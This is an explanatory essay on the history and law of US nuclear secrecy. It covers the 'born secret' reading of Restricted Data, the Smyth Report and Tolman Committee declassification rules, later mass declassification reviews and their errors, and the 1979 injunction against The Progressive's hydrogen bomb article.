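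Information becomes controlled under section 148 only after an official has weighed the harm, whereas Restricted Data is controlled from its creation, before anyone has done so. The dispute over the "born secret" reading is about whether controlling information first makes sense for people outside the government.

### Is private information really born secret?

The text of the Act supports the born secret reading fairly well. Quist points out that the Act lets the government remove information from the Restricted Data category but not add it. Information must therefore enter the category automatically, as soon as it fits the definition. The Act never calls Restricted Data "classified", but it provides for declassifying it, and Quist reasonably concludes that it must have been classified before. He also notes the odd consequence that a private citizen could work out something about a weapon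 and then lack the clearance to possess it.

Wellerstein concludes that the drafters do not seem to have foreseen this reading, even though he remarks that they chose expansive words on purpose. Both can be true, because in 1946 nearly everyone who knew anything secret about the bomb had learned it in government service, so a legislator could write "all data" and think only of the Manhattan Project's files. Lavender's testimony slightly weakens this conclusion, because it shows that the committee had considered a private inventor two months before it added the category. But the question put to him was about patents, and asking how to obtain an invention is different from deciding that a private person's calculations are secret before any official has seen them.

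The drafters' expectations would matter less if the rule had a good justification. According to Quist, the government argues that a new discovery might be so important to national security that it needs immediate and absolute control. Officials cannot classify a discovery before they hear of it, and by the time they do, its author may have published it. Publication would do the same harm whether the author worked at Los Alamos or at home.

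This is a good argument for some discoveries, such as a much easier way to enrich uranium. It is a weaker argument for a category that includes harmless facts along with dangerous ones. It also assumes that the author knows about the law and can recognize a dangerous result. The Berkeley physicists who published on neptunium in 1940 did not recognize that theirs was dangerous. When an author does see the danger, requiring them to consult officials and wait a short time for an answer might achieve much the same with less secrecy.

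The broad reading also gives officials an advantage in any argument, because they do not have to explain when or why a fact became secret. Quist quotes Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for a Department of Energy contractor, who said that the words "born classified" give his profession "unanswerable authority". Steven Aftergood, who reviewed Wellerstein's history for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), calls the classification of private work "constitutionally questionable", because it lets the government restrict what citizens may say about ideas they never got from the government.

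The Department of Energy has partly retreated in practice. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that public interest groups had criticized the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data, and that the department responded with a regulation in 1998. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may now classify private information. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette.

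The regulation fits poorly with the born secret reading. If private information is Restricted Data from the start, the Secretary has nothing left to classify. Quist similarly objects to another part of the 1998 rules, under which officials were not to classify information when there was significant doubt about the need. He argues that the Act itself classifies the information, and he doubts that it leaves officials such a choice. The regulation seems intended to make a very broad statute tolerable. It gives private researchers real protection, but the department can remove that protection by amending the regulation, and only Congress can narrow the Act itself.

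### Patents and payments

Private inventors first encountered the law through patents. The Act denied patent protection to inventions to the extent that they were used to make nuclear material or weapons, and it required inventors to report such work to the Commission. A Patent Compensation Board could pay them. Galison reports that Fermi and his colleagues received $300,000 in 1953 for a 1940 patent on using slow neutrons to cause nuclear reactions, and that Seaborg received $100,000 for his work on plutonium.

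Other claimants got nothing, including the Consolidated Engineering Corporation, which in 1955 sought payment for an instrument that the government was copying for its uranium plants. The company argued that the instrument only analyzed gas and so took no part in production. The court disagreed, because the plants could not produce uranium at the required purity and rate without it. Nobody had tried to keep this instrument secret, but the decision shows how broadly a court could read "production", a word that is also in the definition of Restricted Data.

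### *Scientific American*, 1950

In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to remove parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine cut several sentences and published the rest. According to Quist, it also destroyed the printing plates of the deleted passages and 3,000 copies it had already printed.

The Commission acted by request, backed by the 1946 Act and the threat of prosecution, and did not go to court. Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, so the Commission could treat his article as a possible leak of what he had learned there, without relying on the idea that a private person's thoughts are born secret. Bethe did not oppose all secrecy. He held that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no real secret, but he said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to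 protect" (quoted by Aftergood from Wellerstein's book).

### Centrifuges in the 1960s

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier form collects toward the outside. The Commission began classifying new work on centrifuges around 1960, since the technology fell under the second subject of the definition, the production of special nuclear material.

Quist records that four private companies nevertheless continued centrifuge research under access permits from the Commission. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked them to stop, and all four did. It had now restricted the research itself as well as publication. The companies had little room to resist because they depended on the Commission's permits. Their compliance did not affect foreign companies, which Galison notes were developing centrifuges in the same decade.

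### Laser enrichment, 2001

In 1992 Australian scientists developed SILEX, a process that uses lasers to enrich uranium, according to FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. On 26 June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary had classified parts of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. This was the first use of the 1998 regulation. Officials told Secrecy News that the process might help enrich uranium for weapons as well as for power stations.

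This is the clearest of the three cases, because the government openly claimed power over information that it acknowledged to be private. The claim was not tested in court, however. A department official described the procedure as "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest the decision. They probably had little reason to, since a company needs a government license to enrich uranium in the United States anyway, and secrecy keeps the process from competitors. Classification did not prevent commercial development. FAS later reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, over the objections of arms control advocates who feared the process would help weapons spread.

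The department probably classified at least one private technology besides SILEX. The director of its classification office recalled another case, which involved a different way of enriching uranium with lasers. He was speaking from memory, so there may be more. Secrecy News, which had called the SILEX case unique, then published a correction.

The magazine, the centrifuge companies and the owners of SILEX all cooperated, so no judge had to decide whether the Act could bind them. According to Quist, the government has gone to court only once to control Restricted Data held by a private party that refused to comply. That was in 1979, when it obtained a preliminary injunction against another magazine, *The Progressive*.

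## How officials decide what to release

No government can keep everything about its nuclear program secret. Engineers need data to build reactors, legislators have to vote on budgets, and nuclear explosions are hard to hide. In 1945, before Congress had passed any law on the subject, American officials had to decide what to reveal. They began with a book, the Smyth Report.

### The Smyth Report

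On the weekend after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released a history of the bomb project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist and a consultant to it. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a short account from the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, dates the planning to early 1944. Smyth worked out rules for the book's contents with Richard Tolman, one of General Groves's scientific advisers. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, gives these rules, under which every item had to meet at least one condition on each of three lines:

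1. It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States.
2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce or guess it from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on the production of bombs, or 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

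Smyth also left out the construction of the bomb. Under these rules he could explain that fission releases neutrons, which Joliot's group had published in 1939, but he could not describe techniques for running a separation plant that only people with such a plant could have discovered.

Officials believed that releasing some information would make the rest easier to protect. They expected reporters and politicians to press for details as soon as the bomb fell, and they knew that many of the project's scientists would be eager to talk. The official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, set the same limit for all of them, because scientists could discuss whatever was in it and refuse to go further. Groves wrote in the foreword that "no requests for additional information should be made", and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission faced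 penalties under the Espionage Act. Smyth gave a more democratic reason in the preface, where he wrote that citizens are responsible for national policy and can decide wisely only if they are informed. He did not expect the average citizen to follow the technical material, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to others.

The emphasis on physics helped to protect the work of the chemists, metallurgists and engineers by drawing readers' attention away from it. Physics was the part that foreign scientists could most easily work out for themselves. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues quote Wellerstein's remark that attention to basic physics and to high-level administrative choices "preserved technical secrecy".

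The book still had powerful critics. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called it a serious, though authorized, breach of security. President Eisenhower, knowing that Smyth was in the room, complained that it gave away "too many details, to no useful purpose". Soviet bomb designers read it, and a Russian edition came out in 1946. Quist thinks no later American release was as valuable to countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

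Defenders of the book replied that the bombing had already given away the main secret. Groves told a House committee in October 1945 that nothing could reveal more to foreign scientists than "the fact that the thing went off". Szilard thought the bomb's use had given away half of the scientific secrets and Smyth's book half of the remainder, leaving only engineering know-how. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, had worried about the release before he agreed to it. He estimated the book would save a foreign government no more than three months.

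Chadwick's figure was a guess. No one could learn from the bombing which production methods had worked. Harold Urey told senators that the Americans had set up many alternative methods and discarded many of their lines of research. A reader of the Smyth Report could see which ones they had kept, and could save money as well as time. This probably helped the Soviet Union only modestly, because it already had Fuchs's reports. The book may have been most useful to Soviet engineers who were not allowed to see what the spies had sent.

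Under the rules, officials also judged each item separately. A single fact that 15 scientists could find in a year helps a rival only a little, but a book containing dozens of such facts may save the rival much more than a year.

### The Tolman Committee's tests

The project's scientists still wanted to publish their results, and its contractors pressed the army to declassify reports of their wartime work. In early November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a general policy. Tolman recruited six other scientists, including Oppenheimer and three Nobel laureates, and they delivered a first report on 17 November. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed weapons papers under the policy, quoted much of the report in *Physics Today* in November 1950.

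The committee did not believe that concealing scientific information could help American security in the long run. Its members thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty. The right amount of secrecy therefore depended on how soon war was likely, which the members had no special skill in predicting.

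The committee then listed reasons for and against releasing a piece of information. The reasons for release were that the information would advance science or technology, that people outside the project already largely knew it, or that someone could easily work it out through theory or a minor experiment. The reasons against were that disclosure would endanger military security, weaken the American position in international discussions, or harm the government's patents. The committee considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release but decided against it, perhaps because almost any fact would eventually qualify.

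The committee used these reasons to sort the project's subjects into three groups. It recommended releasing the first group immediately. This group covered basic science with little direct use in production or weapons, along with most medical research, many instruments and the elementary theory of reactors. It also included the chemistry and manufacture of certain fluorine compounds, because industry badly wanted them. The second group was science and technology that would be valuable in peacetime but also had a direct bearing on weapons or their material, such as the theory of production plants. Its release date depended on how likely war seemed. The committee wanted to withhold the third group, which included weapon design and production figures, until the threat of atomic war had really declined.

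It put the size of the weapons stockpile in the third group for a different reason, which was to leave military policy to the president and Congress. Manley complained in 1950 that nobody had ever said how they were supposed to make such a decision.

The committee suggested using the sorted list as a guide for declassification. President Truman and the secretary of war approved the policy, and the first classification guide based on it is dated 30 March 1946.

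### Reading a paper against the guide

Under the 1946 procedure, the director responsible for a government laboratory's work first checked that a paper seemed releasable and would not harm the government's patents. A reviewer in the author's field then compared the paper with the guide, fact by fact. If the director and the reviewer disagreed, a senior reviewer decided. If they agreed, the paper went to a central office for the final decision. Today, the Department of Energy's ordinary rules still require two reviews, and the second reviewer must have special training in declassification.

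The reviewer has to apply the guide, which covers individual facts, to a whole document. If nine of the chemist's ten findings are open and one is secret, the paper cannot be released until someone removes the secret one. Declassifying a single fact may therefore free many documents, or hardly any if nearly all of them contain other secrets.

No guide can list everything. At first the army refused to release any fact that the guide did not specifically call unclassified. Manley protested to Colonel Nichols, Groves's deputy, that the guide could be a body of law covering every possible point, or it could be a basis for the judgment of competent people. The army soon gave way, and reviewers have had to use judgment ever since. Manley described some of the questions they argued about:

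- Does a measurement reveal more because it comes from a weapons laboratory? Its origin may show what the laboratory is interested in. But a capable rival may see the value of the number wherever it comes from.
- If scientists published a value before the war that was accurate to ten percent, should the government withhold one accurate to two percent?
- Is a collection of harmless facts more dangerous than the same facts scattered among journals? Manley granted that a compilation makes a rival's life easier, but he thought any reasonably active competitor would make one for himself.
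- Should the government release facts about plutonium to scientists who have none? They cannot use the facts directly, but one of them might fit those facts into a wider theory that helps everyone, including the weapons laboratories.

Manley's answer on compilations is convincing when applied to a government with a staff of physicists, but less so for a small group that would struggle to find the pieces or recognize which ones belong together.

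The guide itself is secret because, as Manley explained, nobody can define exactly what must stay secret without giving some of it away. If a guide listed the use of a particular alloy in a particular component as secret, anyone who read the entry would learn what the component was made of. The Tolman Committee also worried that the complete guide gave an overall picture of the project. It recommended giving reviewers only the parts they needed, and the army produced six versions.

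This is awkward for authors without a clearance, who cannot look up the rule they may be breaking. The Commission's policy in 1950 was not to comment on general articles by people with no access to secrets, on the ground that a comment might itself reveal something. These authors can consult the published lists of subjects presumed open or secret. They can also request the release of nuclear information, and appeal a refusal, under rules that the Department of Energy (2018) revised.

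Reviewers had declassified only about 500 documents by the end of 1946, which many scientists outside the project dismissed as insignificant. That August, the senior reviewers, including Manley, had told Groves that nobody could keep the facts of nature secret for long, and that trying for even a year or two was bad for the country. In 1948 the Commission listed fields of research that were unlikely to produce secrets, and it let laboratory directors release papers in those fields themselves. Manley called such work "born declassified". Of 1,250 papers declassified in 1949, 60 percent did not go through the central office.

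Articles for the general public were much harder to get released than technical papers. Manley described the review of an imaginary article on the atomic or hydrogen bomb, written by a Commission employee who had carefully avoided using secrets. After the classification office approved the technical content, up to ten or so other offices and divisions could comment, and their recommendations might conflict. The commissioners could then consult a congressional committee, the military and the State Department, and if people still disagreed, the article could go to the president. Manley wrote that the article might be released in the end, but suggested that it might never get through the review.

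### Releasing documents by the thousand

The Commission's second director of classification found it hard to conclude that any release met the strict standard of the 1946 Act. By 1950 the Commission was using a simpler test for much of its information, asking whether a release would help the American program more than a potential enemy's.

Atoms for Peace required much larger releases. American, British and Canadian officials agreed in October 1954 on what they could release, and the Commission then brought scientists and engineers to Oak Ridge to review its secret reports. It began a much larger review in 1971 because the *New York Times* had just published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Commission wanted to be sure none of its own documents were needlessly classified.

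| Review | Documents reviewed | Declassified | Lowered to Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1955 to February 1956 | 30,773 | 10,916 | 8,574 |
| From February 1957 | 18,677 | 9,076 | 5,297 |
| 1971 to 1978 | about 2,782,000 | about 1,457,000 | not reported |

Lowering a report's classification to Confidential also helped industry, because people with the Commission's new limited clearance could then read it. American delegates presented technical information at a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, and much of it came from the agreement with Britain and Canada.

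In 1957 the Commission also declassified nearly all the basic chemistry and practical technology of preparing reactor fuel and processing it after use, except for some details about military reactors and reactors that made weapon material. By 1960 nearly all information about isolating and handling plutonium was open. Quist notes that the same technology can separate plutonium for weapons, and he counts the releases on fuel processing among the most significant the government has made. Officials accepted this risk because they were relying on safeguards and could hardly promote reactors while hiding how to prepare and process the fuel.

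The review of the 1970s was less careful. The Commission normally required two people to approve a declassification, but for this review it required only one. Most reviewers were technical experts without training in classification, and some approved documents outside their own fields. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days. That is about 470 documents per person per day, or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour day.

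In May 1978 a visitor without a clearance found a report containing significant weapon design information in the open section of the Los Alamos library. Reviewers had declassified it by mistake. The Department of Energy picked out about 2,000 declassified weapon reports by their titles and made about 100 of them secret again. A year later the same visitor found another such report. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that six percent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. That figure came from checking only some of the boxes. The department put the error rate for the whole program at one to three percent, which would still mean between 15,000 and 44,000 documents.

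Some of these errors had little to do with speed. Quist points out that authors often put secrets into documents that don't need them. A report on reactors may contain a remark about weapon design, which a reviewer who knows only reactors may miss. Clerks also make mistakes. In 1979, a search of the library's open shelves found 14 reports plainly marked as classified.

### What officials have said about thermonuclear weapons

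For decades the public rarely heard about declassification decisions. Officials usually told only the classification officers who needed to know, so a fact could be legally open for years without anyone outside being aware of it. In 1994 the department began publishing a list of every decision it could find in its files. The seventh edition, the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), has a short section on the principles of thermonuclear weapons, from which one can follow how much officials were prepared to say:

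- In 1951 they released the physics of the light elements. They also allowed general statements connecting well-known reactions of those elements with work on thermonuclear weapons.
- In 1954 they released the date, or estimates of the date, when such a weapon might exist.
- In 1972 they released the fact that a fission explosion, called the "primary", sets off a reaction in fusion fuel, called the "secondary".
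- In 1979 they released the fact that radiation from the fission explosion can be contained and used to compress and ignite fusion fuel in a separate component.
- In 1998 they released three facts about a "pure fusion" weapon, which would need no fission explosion. The department had invested substantially in developing one, the United States neither had one nor was working on one, and no credible design had resulted.

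The first statements placed the weapon in a field of physics that any university taught. Officials added nothing to this part of the list between 1954 and 1972, although the United States had tested a thermonuclear device in 1952. The 1979 statement, released in the year of the *Progressive* case, carries the warning that "any elaboration of this statement will be classified". An official may repeat the released sentence but may not explain it or correct a journalist's wrong guess about the details.

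The 1998 release is unusual because it discloses a failure. If Groves was right that the most useful thing to know about a weapon is that it works, the news that a rich laboratory system had spent heavily on one without success may discourage others from trying. It may also have reassured people who feared the United States was secretly building such a weapon.

Officials were much quicker to release research on controlled fusion, which aims to produce electricity. In 1955 they admitted only that they were interested in it and where the work was going on, but by 1959 they had released everything.

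### The Openness Initiative

On 7 December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced the largest declassification in the department's history at a press conference. Among other things, she disclosed 204 previously unannounced underground nuclear tests. Further large releases followed in 1994, 1996 and 1997. The number of major document reviews run by the department and its contractors rose from two in 1994 to 20 by February 1997, and this time most documents received the usual two reviews. Quist accepts that the 1993 release may have been the largest by volume, but he does not think it revealed as much of use to a weapons program as the Smyth Report had.

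In the mid-1990s the department estimated that all basic science had been open since 1953 and all information on civilian nuclear power since 1959. It estimated that about half the information on uranium separation was open by 1989, and about half the information on weapon technology by 1993. The weapons figure is hard to interpret because one fact can matter more than a thousand others, but the order in which the subjects opened is clear enough.

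The initiative drew attention to what secrecy had hidden, including experiments in which government researchers had exposed people to radiation. A presidential advisory committee reported on these experiments in 1995. According to Quist, the committee found that in 1947 and 1948 Atomic Energy Commission officials had told the classification staff not to release documents about such experiments from the Manhattan Project. Their reasons included "public relations", lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment". None of these was a reason for secrecy under the government's own policy. The Tolman Committee had recommended releasing all medical research at once unless it contained other information that had to stay secret. Roebke (2021), in *To the Grave*, a review of Wellerstein's history, adds that the Commission played down the harm that radiation and nuclear waste did to Pacific Islanders and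 to native peoples in the American Southwest.

Patients who did not know what doctors had given them could not seek treatment or compensation. Secrecy also kept information from the program's overseers. Roebke describes a closed meeting in May 1951 at which members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the Commission for Congress, discussed how to learn the number and location of the country's nuclear weapons. The law entitled them to ask, but the secretary of defense had already refused once, citing security. The public waited about 40 years for even a partial transcript of the meeting.

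Secrecy also made scientists' work harder. Manley wrote in 1950 that considerable parts of biology, medicine, chemistry and mathematics, as well as physics, were advancing in secret. The people doing this work could not share their results with outside colleagues or get their criticism. Nobody has measured how much this slowed research, and it may be impossible to measure.

In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences advised the department to guard a few narrowly defined areas strictly and to relax or end secrecy around the rest. It also wanted anyone who favored classification to bear the burden of proof. Quist objects that this contradicts the Atomic Energy Act, as he does to the department's 1998 rules. Even so, the Academy's proposal could be a good reason to change the Act.

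The department meanwhile reviewed its whole classification policy, including about 50 headquarters guides and 800 local ones. About 50 people, in seven working groups, each attended a few one-day sessions, where they mostly revised drafts by the department's own declassification office. Quist remarks that a skeptic might suspect the office of wanting to keep the changes small. In their final report, dated January 1997, the groups stated that officials must never classify information to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment. They recommended ending the rule that nuclear information is secret from its creation, and protecting 137 especially sensitive topics more strictly. Officials then made many releases, some of them without enough study in Quist's view. Congress did not change the definition of Restricted Data.

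### Searching the archives again

In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify historically valuable records once they were 25 years old, with some exceptions. The order did not apply to Restricted Data, but agencies had filed some nuclear secrets among other classified records, sometimes unmarked. To meet the deadline, some agencies released hundreds of thousands of pages after looking at only a sample. In July 1998 three senators accused officials of a "frenzied attempt" to finish on time at the expense of protecting nuclear secrets.

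Congress responded with a law, effective 17 October 1998, that required agencies to check old records page by page for nuclear information unless they had found the records "highly unlikely" to contain any. The Federation of American Scientists called the law a major setback that would halt all automatic declassification for at least several months.

The spy scares peaked in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing design information about American warheads and the government arrested Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied weapon files. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling defense information. The 1998 law was already in force, so the scares alone cannot explain it, but they made it much easier to argue for stricter controls. Congress then extended the law to records that archives had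 already opened. This was an odd remedy for espionage, because the accusations concerned secrets inside the laboratories, not records already open to the public.

The Department of Energy sent reviewers into the National Archives to look for nuclear information that other agencies had released by mistake. The information had legally remained secret, so the reviewers could remove the pages without reclassifying anything. In 1999 they examined 948,000 pages and found 14,890 that contained nuclear information, or about 1.6 percent. The rate then fell steeply as they moved to other files.

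*DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) quotes figures that the historian William Burr had published that August. By then the reviewers had gone through 204 million pages, at a cost of nearly $22 million, and found 2,766 documents containing classified information, about one for every 74,000 pages. The review cost almost $8,000 for each document found and about $3,300 for each page withdrawn. At that rate, fewer than 7,000 pages were withdrawn, but 14,890 had already been reported in 1999, so officials were probably counting pages in different ways.

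The number of pages found to contain classified information varied between batches of files. A report of May 2006 recorded nine such pages in more than 2.5 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* criticized the Department of Energy for trying to avoid every risk, however old or harmless the information, while historians had no access to the records. But the next report, in August, recorded 736 pages in about 465,000, so the department could not safely have assumed that the remaining files contained no classified information.

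Burr understood why the department wanted weapon design information back, though he wondered whether an adversary would have found it among so many pages. He mainly objected that reviewers also removed documents with little or no sensitivity, because their guidelines did not distinguish these from the dangerous ones. The review also closed files to historians. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the plan, records still being processed stayed closed until the checks were complete. Researchers could request particular records, but the department would review an average of no more than 1,000 requested pages a week.

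The department also became less open about its own decisions. It marked the last edition of its declassification list, from 2002, "Official Use Only" and did not publish it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009) reported that the department had released the edition in response to a freedom of information request. One new entry was a minor fact about how manufacturers make a part of a gas centrifuge.

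In March 2006, while Energy Department reviewers were still searching the archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence began posting online documents that American forces had captured in Iraq. It did so under pressure from Republicans in Congress. Supporters hoped that volunteers would translate the documents and find evidence about Saddam Hussein's weapons programs. Some of the papers came from Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. In early November the *New York Times* asked officials about experts' fears that these papers revealed too much about weapon design, and the government took the site down. By then anyone could have made copies. Because the papers were Iraqi, they had no American marking to warn the people who posted them, and a search for old American secrets in the National Archives could not have caught the mistake.

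The rules from the 1990s are still in force. A defense law of 18 December 2025 moved them into Title 10 of the United States Code, which deals with the armed forces. Section 6231, *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), requires the Secretary of Energy to have the department's national security documents checked for Restricted Data before they are released. It also forbids the secretary to declassify documents automatically if that could disclose Restricted Data. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* (1954), Section 6231 restates a provision of February 1996.

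Section 6232 of the U.S. Code, *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*, keeps the earlier law's page-by-page check, its exception for records "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear information, and its starting date of 17 October 1998. It repeats the order for a report on mistaken releases before that date, which the department delivered in 1999. The secretary must still report newly discovered mistakes to Congress every two years. Agencies must also plan how far they will use automated technology to find nuclear secrets in old records. The National Archives' copy of the earlier law, *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*, already includes this requirement.

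## The hydrogen bomb article and the 1979 court case

The review rules apply to documents that the government holds. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, wrote an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In March 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to bar the magazine from printing it. No court had previously considered whether Restricted Data could include what a private author had worked out for himself.

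### How Morland wrote the article

The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, wanted to slow the nuclear arms race, and they thought secrecy kept the public from debating it. In 1978 they asked Morland, a former air force officer and commercial pilot who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, to write about that secrecy. According to DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), in *Born Secret*, he spent six months interviewing Department of Energy officials, visiting weapons factories and museums, and reading the Congressional Record. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, adds that Morland used encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb.

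DeVolpi and his three co-authors were scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, which does not design weapons. They later gave evidence on the magazine's side, so their book is partisan, but they saw the article before the government did. When Day sent them a draft in February 1979, they found serious errors, a couple of ideas that were new to them, and none of the measurements a builder would need. They could not tell how closely the design resembled a real warhead. All four agreed that only a large, technically advanced nation could develop a weapon from the article, and only by spending billions of dollars. Most of them thought publication would do no harm, because the technical information was either wrong or easy to work out for anyone able to use it. George Stanford was less sure. He told Day that the article might take some of the mystique out of the hydrogen bomb and so prompt research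 that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day replied that removing the mystique was one of the main reasons to publish.

A graduate student who had received another draft gave it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish. When the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy and told the editors he had done so. They then submitted the final version themselves, with a covering letter in which Day asked the department to verify the article's technical accuracy. It was delivered on 27 February, according to the judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979).

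On 1 March the department's chief lawyer telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day an assistant secretary met the editors and offered to help them rewrite the secret passages so that they could print the rest. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer answered that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued on 8 March. The federal judge in Madison withdrew, and on 9 March Robert Warren, a judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order barring publication until he could hold a hearing.

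### The government's case

Government lawyers argued that the article's origin did not matter. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a newspaper column by a lawyer and New York Times Company executive, quotes from their briefs. In one, they said that Restricted Data in the article could be Morland's "original work product" and still be secret. They argued that Congress had made such information "classified at birth" so that nobody could release it before officials had assessed it.

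The government's lawyers also had to address Morland's use of open sources. They conceded that some of his information was public but said the article had a core that nobody had published. They also said it was dangerous to present together certain concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. Under this compilation argument, public facts can become secret when an author combines them. Published material on hydrogen bombs included correct statements, wrong ones and many that were irrelevant. A reader had to know which to trust and how they fitted together, so an accurate selection could tell a foreign scientist something that no single source did.

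Goodale objected that every invention combines facts that are already public. He also thought that if Morland could write such an article easily, plenty of people elsewhere could too. A compilation of public facts can still be dangerous, as an invention can, but his first point shows how broad the argument is, because it would give the government ownership of almost any original thinking about nuclear weapons. His second point, like Manley's view of compilations in 1950, is more convincing when applied to governments than to small groups.

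Finally, the government argued that the harm would be irreversible. The secretary of state swore that publishing Morland's article would help thermonuclear weapons spread and "irreparably impair" national security, and the secretary of defense gave a similar warning. Hans Bethe, whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had censored in 1950, swore that the public literature did not contain the design concepts Morland described.

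The government may also have wanted a precedent. On 10 March the secretary of energy, James Schlesinger, telephoned editors at four leading newspapers. When one asked whether he was concerned about the precedent or the article itself, he answered, "Both. Either would be sufficient," according to DeVolpi and colleagues.

### The magazine's case

The magazine relied mainly on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government might forbid a newspaper to print the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, the court refused the government's request to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely"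 cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. The magazine's lawyers argued that the harm in this case was conjecture and that the country was not at war.

They also argued that any diligent person could find what was in the article, and that other nations already had the information or could get it. If so, publication would give no foreign nation an advantage, and the Act's penalties would not apply.

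Goodale also objected that the Act forbids people to "communicate" Restricted Data but does not mention publishing it. The Espionage Act uses both words in different places, and a judge in the Pentagon Papers case had concluded that Congress meant different things by them. Warren was "convinced" that communicating included publishing in a magazine, but did not explain why.

The editors also had to explain why readers needed the technical details. Even the Argonne scientists had at first thought that Morland could criticize secrecy with far fewer of them. Knoll swore that publication would show that the country's security did not depend on an "oppressive and ineffective" system of secrecy. Showing this required some detail, because Morland could hardly prove that an amateur had found the secret without printing what he had found.

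### Warren's decision

Warren decided the matter on sworn written statements, some of them secret, without hearing the experts questioned. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because the conditions would have limited what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances, and so read evidence that they could not discuss with their clients. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suggested a panel of independent experts, but Warren declined, saying that a panel would only add opinions.

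The judge found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He also accepted a version of the compilation argument, writing that Morland had needed skill to recognize what was relevant and to ask the right questions. Because he relied on both findings, his ruling does not show that a judge would ban an article made up entirely of public facts.

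He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also takes advanced industry and a team of capable scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation avoid wasting time on approaches that fail. He noted that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American success. As an example, he described an error that French physicists made in the late 1930s in calculating chain reactions, which nobody noticed for about a year. The example supports his point that capable people miss simple ideas, but it also suggests that they soon find them.

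Warren then weighed the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, so he thought the restraint would do little harm. He compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime. He distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and no specific statute had allowed a court to suppress them.

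Warren was right that publication is harder to reverse than an injunction, but he said little about how likely each mistake was, which a judge also has to consider. If a small chance of catastrophe is enough, a court could ban nearly anything about nuclear weapons. Warren wrote in his discussion that the article "could possibly" help a nation move faster, but in his formal findings that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". He did not explain why he moved from "could possibly" to "will". It is also hard to see how the damage would be immediate, because a country needs an atomic bomb before it can build a hydrogen bomb. In a letter that April, Bethe named South Africa and Argentina as his main worries, followed by India and Brazil, and acknowledged that only India among them had an atomic bomb.

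The Act also required "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Knoll had sworn that he was "totally convinced" publication would benefit the country. Warren nonetheless found the requirement met, so he must have considered what the defendants had grounds to expect rather than what they hoped. His explanation was brief and rested mainly on his view that not all the data were equally public. He recorded the officials' warnings of 1 and 2 March but did not say that they gave the defendants reason to believe harm would follow. If a warning is enough, officials can meet the requirement for any author by issuing one.

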